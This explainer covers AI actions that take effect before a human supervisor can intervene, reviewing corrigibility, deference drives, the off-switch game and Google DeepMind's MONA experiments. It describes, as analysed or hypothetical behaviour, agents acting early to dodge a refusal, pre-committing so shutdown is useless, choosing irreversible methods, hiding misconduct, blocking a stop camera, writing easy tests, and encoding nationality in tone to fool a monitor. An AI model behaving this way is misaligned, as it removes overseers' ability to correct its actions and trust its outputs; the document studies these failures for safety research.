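# Fait accompli actions: when an AI acts before its human supervisor can intervene

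## Deferential AI and actions that come before review

A fait accompli, in the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI), is an action that has taken effect, and that nobody can or will undo, by the time the supervisor could object. The supervisor is whoever has the right to approve, stop or correct the system, whether one person at a keyboard or a regulator. As early as 1960, Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over.

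This warning from Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies even if machines never rebel, though he did think they might one day dominate their makers. A driver reacts too slowly, and the car has already hit the wall. A sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and would drown while looking up the spell that stops it. A factory owner programs the plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. All three would stop the machine if they could, but they lack either the time or the information. Wiener compared the lack of information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the muscles send back no signals about where the body is.

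Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. This is hard, and much later work on AI safety assumes that nobody will manage it at the first attempt. A mistaken purpose becomes survivable if people can correct the machine afterwards. But correction also takes time, so Wiener's problem recurs. A machine that would stop if told to may finish acting before anyone can tell it.

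### Corrigibility and deference

A machine that accepts correction is usually called "corrigible". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such an agent. It should at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes ensuring that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

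An ordinary goal-directed agent has reasons not to defer to its supervisor, because it will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Soares and colleagues study this problem in a three-step model. The agent takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, knowing whether they pressed the button. If they didn't, the agent's score comes from the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals. If they did, the agent gets a fixed score for shutting down.

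The reward for shutting down has to be set carefully. The agent does better by blocking the button whenever δ(v − c) > pχ, where δ is how much blocking raises the chance that the button stays unpressed, v is the value of carrying on after blocking it, and c is the reward for shutting down. χ is the loss to the task from blocking, and p is the chance that the programmers would have left the button alone anyway. If c is too low, the agent blocks the button, but if c is too high, the agent has a reason to make the programmers press it, by misbehaving if necessary.

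The timing of a₁ matters for faits accomplis because the agent takes it before the programmers have done anything. Soares and colleagues require that the agent have no incentive to block the button or to cause it to be pressed, that it shut down when the programmers press it, and that any agents it builds also obey shutdown. Otherwise it should pursue the goals it has, which the programmers may have specified wrongly. An agent could therefore wreck something valuable at a₁, leave the button working, shut down when asked, and still meet every condition. The conditions protect the programmers' power to correct the agent, but not their power to correct what it has already done. Soares and colleagues offer the button as a small model of correction and do not claim that it covers everything.

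Deference, which means yielding to the supervisor, is narrower than corrigibility. Here, a deference drive is a built-in part of an agent's reward that favours yielding or penalises defiance. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent whose reward has five terms in strict order of weight. The heaviest, for deference, is +1 when the agent waits for a human's reply and −1 when it acts without waiting. Separate terms cover keeping the off switch usable and avoiding irreversible changes, and the task itself comes last. Nayebi proves that this agent's best policy is always to wait in a single round of the off-switch game, a formal model in which a machine chooses between acting and letting a human decide. A drive that only penalises going against an answer does not guarantee waiting, because it has no effect until the human answers.

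### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

Most arguments about corrigibility don't specify how the agent works internally. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, focuses on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that can do everything people can do by thinking and that learns the way the human brain does. This way of learning is called model-based reinforcement learning. Reward trains the system, and the system builds a model of the world that it uses to plan.

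*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2026), the third post in an introductory series, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is noise early in life, but over the years it learns to model the world and make useful plans. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts where a human's rewards social status, so their fairly similar learning systems end up doing very different things. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that the Learning Subsystem acquires. Byrnes's examples of such concepts include debt and popularity, and "my supervisor" would presumably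 be another.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers rather than evolution would write the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward the AI gets at each moment. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, points out that they could write whatever reward function they liked, but he worries about the obvious choices. A drive to increase a bank balance, for example, would work well until the AI became competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. He also lists, as a possible drive, doing whatever the human supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to implement it. Still, Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, regards the choice of reward function as by far the most important point at which designers can intervene.

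It is unclear how much of this is right about brains. A sympathetic writer in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect to find instructions hard-coded by evolution. It is also unclear whether anyone will build AGI this way. Byrnes thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and if they are right, his picture of the brain has much less to offer AI safety.

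People now fix AI systems by training an agent and watching it. If it misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to break down once an AI plans well enough to treat its programmers' intervention as one more obstacle and prepare for it. The main reason to give an AI a deference drive is that a working one would preserve the loop, since even an AI with the wrong goals would let its programmers correct it.

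An AI could acquire a drive to defer in more than one way. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes (revised 2026) distinguishes "controlled" AGI, whose makers aim for a definite motive such as doing whatever they ask, from "social-instinct" AGI, whose makers adapt the innate drives behind human sociability. Those drives include "Approval Reward", a hypothesised innate reward for other people's approval. While explaining why an AGI's early training matters, Byrnes also says he expects AGI "to take irreversible actions quickly". If he is right, a drive that starts to work only after the supervisor has reacted will often start too late to prevent those actions.

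### The nearest unblocked strategy

If programmers do manage to build in a penalty for defiance, they still face a general problem with prohibitions. When they penalise the option an agent ranks highest, the agent is likely to switch to the most similar option that doesn't trigger the penalty. The standard account of this problem is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

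The article's running example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that by 100 points, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans research into a new one. When they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. After one more patch, it goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well. By the time it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

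The pattern arises only when three conditions hold. First, the agent must choose actions by their consequences, so that when one action is forbidden it favours others that lead to the same end. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to search by hand. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square has the same effect, but nobody can list every chemical or trick that could substitute for heroin. Third, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is also rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. Where all three conditions hold, Arbital recommends giving the AI a conservative list of permitted actions instead of an ever-growing list of forbidden ones. Soares and colleagues are blunter about penalties, which they compare to fixing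 a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agreed with most of this but drew a different conclusion. Commenting on the Arbital article, he called systems that maximise something while ruling out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "totally doomed", and so thought it unlikely that anyone would build them. He took the difficulty as a reason not to give an AI an explicit, directly defined goal, and expected reasonable researchers to mostly explore other designs. The article's author suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether advanced agents will search a rich space of options for the highest-scoring one. The author thought they would, and was willing to bet that even agents designed to act on human approval would do so once somebody had worked out the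 details.

Christiano's reply does not solve the problem with the deference drive. A brain-like AGI learns from a reward function that programmers write, and combining a reward for getting things done with a penalty for defiance looks very much like "maximise X except Y". If such designs are unworkable, so is an AGI with a deference drive. If Christiano is wrong about what people will build, someone will build one and encounter the problem in practice.

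An agent that valued deferring for its own sake might avoid this problem, since it would have no reason to look for a way around review. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith expects a lot of safety to rest on motives of roughly this type, which are closer to virtue or rule-following than to concern for long-term outcomes. He still lists the nearest unblocked strategy among the standard concerns about such motives, because an AI that has them may also have long-term goals of its own.

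### Acting before the supervisor has spoken

An agent penalised for defiance can easily avoid the penalty by acting before its supervisor gives an instruction. Suppose such an agent is arranging a company's office move, and the cheapest plan involves giving up the old lease today. The supervisor would probably refuse if asked. After a refusal, the agent would have to either drop the plan or defy the supervisor and incur the penalty. If it gives up the lease before the supervisor has considered the question, it disobeys no instruction, but the action and its result are the same as if it had defied a refusal.

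This does not show that a deferential agent would behave this way. An agent that treated a foreseeable refusal as a refusal would keep the lease. It is unclear whether a drive trained on encounters with actual orders would generalise to refusals the agent only foresees, and nobody has a brain-like AGI on which to test this.

The agent's room to act depends on the review gap, the time between an action and the supervisor's first chance to notice it and respond. An objection may also come too late for reasons other than the length of this gap, and faits accomplis take at least four forms.

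A fast action is complete before the supervisor can review it. For example, a driver takes a motorway exit while the passenger is still unfolding the map, and the next chance to turn round is fifteen miles on. Whether an action counts as fast depends on how long review takes. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without running quickly, because the bad news took six months to reach him.

An irreversible action can be slow. For example, someone might spend an afternoon felling an old pear tree while their partner is at work. For most of that time, a phone call would save the tree, but by evening the damage can't be undone.

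With a pre-committed action, the effects occur even if the agent obeys an order to stop. Suppose a tenant schedules an angry email to the landlord for noon. At eleven a flatmate says to drop the quarrel, and the tenant agrees but doesn't cancel the email, so it goes out at noon. A shutdown button is a poor defence against pre-committed actions and may make things worse, since it switches off the agent, which is best placed to cancel them.

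An action that creates dependence can still be formally reversed, but reversing it does more harm once people have come to depend on the result. Suppose a father brings a puppy home on Friday, and the breeder will take it back until Monday. By Sunday the children have named it. Their mother can still say no, but that would now hurt the children more than it would have on Friday.

Nobody in these examples disobeyed an instruction, because the actions came before any instruction or made it pointless. Nobody hid anything either. The father with the puppy wants the whole family to see it. An AI could log every step, announce what it had done within a second and answer every question truthfully, and its supervisor would be fully informed but unable to change what had happened. Concealment makes the problem worse by lengthening the review gap, but the problem can occur even when a supervisor has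 ruled out lying.

Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from deliberate attempts to act before review, because both can leave the supervisor in exactly the same position. Both also count as faits accomplis, since the definition depends on timing. They differ in why the agent acted when it did, and one way to probe that is to imagine a shorter review gap. Suppose the partner had been at home all afternoon. Someone who sincerely believed that the two of them had agreed about the pear tree would still get out the saw, and would hear the objection in time, while someone who was counting on an empty house would leave the saw in the shed. With an AI, the log of a single incident is rarely enough to tell which happened, so investigators would want to run the same task with the supervisor present and absent. The answer matters more for judging the agent's goals than for saving the tree, since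 a rule that nobody starts cutting until both partners are home works in either case.

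## A brain-like AGI with a built-in drive to defer

The designer of a deference drive has to decide what triggers it. The obvious choice is for the agent to lose reward if it carries on after the supervisor tells it to stop. It could also lose reward if the supervisor turns out to be unhappy with something it did, even if nobody had forbidden it. A designer could also try to make the agent dislike a bad plan while it is still thinking about it, because it imagines the supervisor disapproving.

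Any of these drives gives an agent a reason to respect a clear refusal, but their effects differ when the agent can act before the supervisor has refused.

### What an agent gains by acting first

In an invented example, an agent is considering an action that it would value at 10 once finished. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the supervisor would refuse permission, and it values defying a refusal at -100.

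If the agent asks and accepts the answer, it gets 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. If it hears a refusal and goes ahead anyway, it gets 10 − 100 = −90, so it won't do that. But if only orders trigger the drive, and the agent acts without asking, it gets 10, which is 6 more than it would average by asking.

Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would not change the agent's behavior or the difference of 6, because the agent already obeys every refusal it hears. Lowering the penalty to 5 would narrow the difference to 3, but only because the agent would then ask, hear the refusal and go ahead anyway.

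In practice the supervisor may be able to undo the action, or may find out about it and be displeased, and waiting for her answer may cost something. Let V be the value of the finished action to the agent, and r the probability that the supervisor would refuse. Let q be the chance that an action she would have refused stays done, p the chance that she detects it, d the cost to the agent of her later displeasure, and c the cost of waiting. On average, the two options are worth:

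- asking first: (1 − r)V − c
- acting first: (1 − r)V + r(qV − pd)

The term (1 − r)V covers the cases where the supervisor would have agreed, and it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the gain from acting first:

r(qV − pd) + c

With q = 1 and no displeasure or cost of waiting, this comes to 0.6 × 10 = 6, as before.

If waiting carries no penalty, the agent does better by acting first whenever qV is greater than pd. The probability of refusal then affects only the size of the gain. If waiting does carry a penalty, the agent does better by asking only when pd is greater than qV + c/r, so it takes more displeasure to make the agent ask when a refusal is unlikely. With c = 1, the expected displeasure has to exceed about 11.7 if the supervisor would refuse 60% of the time, and 30 if she would refuse 5% of the time. Acting without asking when a refusal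 is unlikely isn't always a fault, since few people check with their boss before a routine task like ordering printer paper.

A brain-like AGI could learn to act without asking even if it never did this calculation. It would only need to find from experience that acting without asking tended to turn out better for it than asking first.

### The four forms of fait accompli

The table below applies the formula to the four forms of fait accompli, again with invented figures. V is 10 and r is 0.6 throughout. d is zero for a drive that responds only to orders, because the agent acts before anyone gives an order.

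| Form | Figures | Gain if only orders count | Gain if later displeasure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, in plain view | q = 1, p = 1, d = 100, c = 1 | 7 | −53 |
| Irreversible but slow | q = 0.5, p = 1, d = 100, c = 0 | 3 | −57 |
| Pre-committed, hard to trace | q = 1, p = 0.05, d = 100, c = 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Creates dependence | q = 0.9, p = 1, d = 5, c = 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

If only orders count, the AI gains by acting first in every row. It gains least from the slow action, because the supervisor has an even chance of ordering it to stop before it finishes.

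The agent can often influence q as well. Suppose it can do the same job in two ways, one that the supervisor would almost certainly undo (q = 0.1) and one that she can't undo (q = 1). By acting before she can intervene, the agent gains 0.6 with the first method and 6 with the second. So an agent that faithfully obeys orders to stop can have a reason to prefer the method that nobody can reverse, which is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

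Pre-commitment is the most direct way to raise q. An agent halfway through a slow job may be ordered to stop. Before that happens, it can put the rest of the job on a timer, or pay a contractor in advance and tell him not to wait for confirmation. The agent still stops at once when ordered, but the job continues without it. This raises q from 0.5 to 1 and the gain from 3 to 6, so the agent would give up as much as 3 to make the arrangement.

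The designers could require any agents the AI builds to obey shutdown too, as Soares and colleagues do. That would stop a second AI left running, but not a letter already in the post. They could also define an order to stop as an order to cancel everything the agent has set going. That would work for a scheduled email, but the agent can't cancel a letter it has already posted. To keep the letter from being sent, the drive would have to affect the agent while it was still deciding whether to post it.

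### Displeasure after the fact

A drive based on the supervisor's later displeasure works much better against actions in plain view. Even without an order, the agent knows that the supervisor will be unhappy when she sees the felled tree. With q = 1, d = 100 and no loss from waiting, asking is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 10%.

The agent can also gain by lowering the chance of detection. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this type of training rewards concealment because programmers can only punish the misconduct they detect. A penalty for stealing is therefore hard to tell apart from a penalty for getting caught stealing. Some rule-breaking will always go undetected and earn reward, so an agent that learns to follow the rules except when it can get away with breaking them will score better than one that always follows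 them.

Setting traps for the agent would be of limited help. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times and punished harshly. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting to take the inmates abroad. Nobody would expect him to stay in his cell, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't change his wish to leave. Byrnes admits that his general argument isn't airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. But the problem remains if it sometimes finds the strategy of acting before the supervisor can intervene.

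A long delay before the reward can make supervisors more likely to detect misconduct. In *Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025), a supervisor gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if it turns this into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, he waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or suspicious. He alone decides what counts as suspicious, so the AI has a good reason to ask him first when it is unsure. But if the AI ruins an innocent firm in its first month, withholding the reward after an audit will not bring the firm back. Byrnes calls the plan terrible because a sufficiently capable AI would rather seize the button or manipulate the supervisor.

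The agent may also learn to avoid the wrong thing. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to become attached to the reward button because it sees someone press it just before each reward. By the same mechanism, an AI that sees a frown before each penalty could learn to avoid frowns. He considers hiding the signal by having the programmers pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and apply the score before restarting it. Sending a good email would then feel satisfying to the AI. He doubts this would work either, and expects the AI to want to copy itself onto the internet.

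Better detection doesn't help with actions that create dependence. In the table, the supervisor is certain to find out, but by then she is used to the result and only mildly annoyed. The agent could even choose its actions to have this effect.

### Approval Reward and the imagined supervisor

The remaining option is a drive that responds to imagined disapproval. Byrnes thinks people already have one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes two parts of the human reward function that he considers useful for AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is in pain. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you, so it feels good when someone you admire is pleased with you and bad when she is annoyed.

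Byrnes thinks that just imagining the person's reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward, and that people do this all day, mostly without noticing. Over the years this turns into pride, so someone whose heroes value honesty comes to enjoy thinking of himself as honest. Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit that would produce all this, but as far as he knows, nobody has identified the cells involved.

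*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an older AI proposal with a similar structure. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur only predicts his ratings. Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do limited damage. For example, if Hugh were too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur would become half-hearted rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants.

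Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to keep this idea without iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training methods Christiano paired with it, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well. He starts from two problems that the alignment researcher Abram Demski described in 2018. Both are versions of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward.

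In the easy problem, an agent tries to maximise the output of a utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. Its best plan may be to rewrite the formula so that it gives higher scores. The solution is to score every plan with the current formula, which usually gives a low score to a plan to rewrite it. In the hard problem, the score comes from a human, and the agent's best plan may be to deceive or brainwash her. The matching solution is to have the human, as she is now, judge the plan. She would dislike a proposal to brainwash her, even though she would be delighted with the agent afterwards.

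Byrnes's human example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires an honest man, also called Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into believing he is honest. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination knows about the trick while Alex is still planning it and is appalled, so the plan becomes unattractive to Alex before he has done anything.

The same process could cover actions that nobody has forbidden yet. For example, the agent with the office lease could give it up before its supervisor had considered the question. The real supervisor would be displeased only after the lease was gone, but the agent can imagine her objecting while it is still in force. It can also imagine her objecting to the timing, because it knows that it plans to act today to avoid a refusal tomorrow. Imagining her reaction is no harder for an action that can't be undone,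 such as posting a letter, than for one that can, such as scheduling an email.

Imagined disapproval adds a penalty, a, to going ahead without asking, so the gain from acting first becomes r(qV − pd) + c − a. The chance of detection doesn't multiply a, so the agent can't reduce this penalty by hiding what it does. In the original example, any a above 6 makes asking the better choice even if the supervisor would never find out. Human feelings seem to work like this in the short term. Byrnes compares a guilty conscience to the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the unease.

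Nobody knows how to build this into an AI. Nearly all reward functions in current research depend on what a system does, whereas this one would have to depend on what it is thinking. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch people, perhaps on YouTube, until it has formed concepts of human emotions. Programmers would then look inside the system to find and label those concepts. The AI would also need to talk with real people chosen by the programmers, and it would learn to want their approval.

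### Irreversible actions that a supervisor would want

A good imagined supervisor wouldn't object to every irreversible action. Max Harms, who argues for training AI with corrigibility as its only goal, thinks a preference for reversible actions follows from corrigibility and is not its foundation. He illustrates this with stories about Cora, a perfectly corrigible agent, and Prince, the man she serves.

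In one story, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room, blows it out, and tells Prince. If that was a mistake, he can relight the candle, but he couldn't have recovered the burned wax if she had wrongly left it burning. Cora cares about keeping Prince able to correct her, and reversible actions usually help with that.

If Prince ordered Cora to sacrifice him to save five other people, she would check repeatedly that he understood, look for a way to save everyone, and then obey. In another scenario, a journalist corners her while she is out buying bread. She has no time to consult Prince and no reversible option, since even walking away in silence would leave an impression she couldn't take back. She gives a polite, vague answer, then postpones her errand and hurries home to tell him.

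This is why penalizing irreversibility alone would be a crude substitute for deference. Someone who asks an assistant to shred her old bank statements wants them shredded, but she would be angry if the assistant shredded something she had not had a chance to look at. Harms's stories describe how a deferential agent should behave without explaining how to train one.

### When the imagined supervisor gets it wrong

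The first difficulty is that the supervisor may not understand the plan. Even a person considers several plans a second, according to Byrnes, and useful work by AGIs might involve billions or trillions of judgements. No human could make them all, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the supervisor, which may be as ignorant as she is. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology that considers "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor has no opinion on these because she doesn't know what they are. If the imagined supervisor is indifferent, a is zero and she gives no protection. If she disapproves of everything unfamiliar, the AI can't invent anything.

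Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two minds limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, although the hypothetical Hugh can have hours to think and many assistants. He also shows how a careless rating system could lead to disaster. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh should rate crossing badly unless Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, or rate a disastrous crossing far worse than an unnecessary detour. Christiano adds that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur has predicted him correctly, so that Arthur also asks when he is wrongly confident.

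The imagined supervisor may also drift from the real one. A commenter on Byrnes's post about approval-directed agents pointed out that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback loop corrects it. Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan. He was interested in the fact that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident nobody will find out, since this shows that a brain can do it.

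A lot depends on how the AI acquires its idea of the supervisor. In the *Notes*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways of coming to take pride in something. For example, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and that love becomes part of his self-image. A deference drive could work the first way, which seems natural, if the AI wanted its supervisor's approval and she approved of deference. But every time she approved, the AI would have made a good impression on her. Byrnes thinks an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than it would learn to be honest. An AI that had learned only to seem deferential would again worry about detection.

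He prefers the second way, at least for honesty. An innate dislike of confusion might grow into pride in finding things out and explaining them clearly. It is much less obvious which innate pleasure would grow into pride in waiting for permission.

Updating the imagined supervisor creates another problem, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a signal continually labels things as good or bad, and the AI learns these labels as gut reactions. If the AI never stops learning from the signal, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it does stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and the old reactions will gradually lose their meaning.

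Faits accomplis make the first half of this dilemma worse. A supervisor who has got used to a finished action may say that she doesn't mind it. If the AI learns from her answer, its imagined supervisor will object less the next time. Freezing the imagined supervisor early would prevent this, but the AI would then be deferring to someone who had never heard of many of the things it was planning. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. If he has to choose, he mostly leans towards letting the AI keep learning, because people already live that way.

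### Other motives

Even if the imagined supervisor understands the plan and matches the real one, the AI may go ahead anyway. Byrnes concedes that Alex might deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride. In the formula, an a of 10 is enough to make the AI defer when V is 10 but not when V is 100, because the gain before subtracting a is then 60. A drive to defer could therefore work on small errands but fail on the most important projects.

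Byrnes works through this in the *Notes* in two debates between his pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist suspects that people behave well only because there is always a slim chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI might make plans where getting caught would be absurd to imagine, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist answers that people also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, though they can't expect either to catch them. He adds that Byrnes's motive looks more like pride than fear, because he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind and is hardly bothered by annoying someone when he is sure he is right.

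The pessimist replies that people start thinking and behaving badly when they have no social contact or too much power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. One statesman is weak evidence for this, especially since Lee's power was not absolute.

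The second debate concerns an AI that wants to bring about some future state of the world and also takes pride in respecting human norms. The pessimist fears that the AI will reach its goal by slowly changing the norms, without ever violating one or even intending the change. By the time people might object, they would no longer want to. The optimist asks why the AI's pride would cover only the short term, and argues that an AI that cared about respecting people would notice what it was doing to them over the years and disapprove of that too.

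Byrnes thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on finding the right balance between the motives, which he doesn't know. His essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) explains why he can't simply add a rule against manipulation. People distinguish good advice from manipulation, but he has found no definition of the difference that he could give to an AI. Harms hasn't found one either, and suggests penalising both as a stopgap. Byrnes objects that even telling someone a plain fact can change what she wants.

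Byrnes also doesn't recommend deference as an AGI's main motive. He considers corrigibility "strictly worse and harder" than his current favourite, an AI that loves working out what is true and will tell people things they don't want to hear. He argues that an AI that wants immediate approval will flatter its supervisor, and one that wants her eventual approval will brainwash her. But he admits that his truth-loving AI might escape control and act on its own if it cared too much about the future. That would be a very large fait accompli, and such an AI would seem to need some form of deference too.

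### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related idea on existing AI systems in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They trained agents on an overseer's judgement of each step instead of on what happened later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it can expect later, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. An action that earns nothing now can therefore be worthwhile because it makes a large reward possible later. MONA drops the later rewards and trains the agent to maximise only rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only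 if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. They proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

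One of their three experiments is very close to a fait accompli. An agent in a small grid world earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. But there are two boxes, and an agent that pushes one in front of the camera can then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera makes its signal to stop come too late, so the agent never has to resist it. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

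The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. The comparison covered ten training runs per method.

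The remaining experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

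It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch didn't affect its performance. The results held over five runs.

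Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the rewritten application, and used the result as the approval instead of asking an overseer whether the application looked good. The agent went back to cheating by hiding the nationality in the application's tone, and the frozen copy picked it up. This supports judging plans in advance, because the agent could exploit results again once approval depended on them, even though it still looked only one step ahead.

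The approval didn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random noise to the overseer's estimates in the grid world, agents could still do the task without cheating. With a lot of noise, however, they had to plan further ahead to do it well, which made cheating more likely.

MONA limits an agent's abilities. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones. In his post on scheming, Byrnes rejects it for brain-like AGI, mainly because he thinks it would limit the AI's capabilities too much.

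MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm. But many faits accomplis are a single step, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment, and it isn't clear how to divide them further. For these, safety depends on whether the overseer sees the danger in advance. A low rating from her trains the agent to be less likely to delete such a folder in future, but MONA doesn't delay a deletion while she decides.

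## The off-switch game: when acting pays more than waiting

An agent with a deference drive has goals of its own and gives them up only when the drive is strong enough. Another approach is to build an agent that wants only what its supervisor wants but is unsure what that is, so it has its own reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

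The game has two players, a robot and the human who supervises it. The robot is considering a single action, which would be worth U to the human. She knows U but can't specify it for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which gives her U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is always the same as hers.

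### Why an uncertain robot waits

Suppose the robot thinks that U, the action's value to its human supervisor, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the supervisor will approve the action in the good case and switch the robot off in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

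Waiting comes out at least as well whatever the robot believes. A supervisor who always chooses correctly turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. In the example it is better by 6, the harm the robot expects her to prevent (0.3 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

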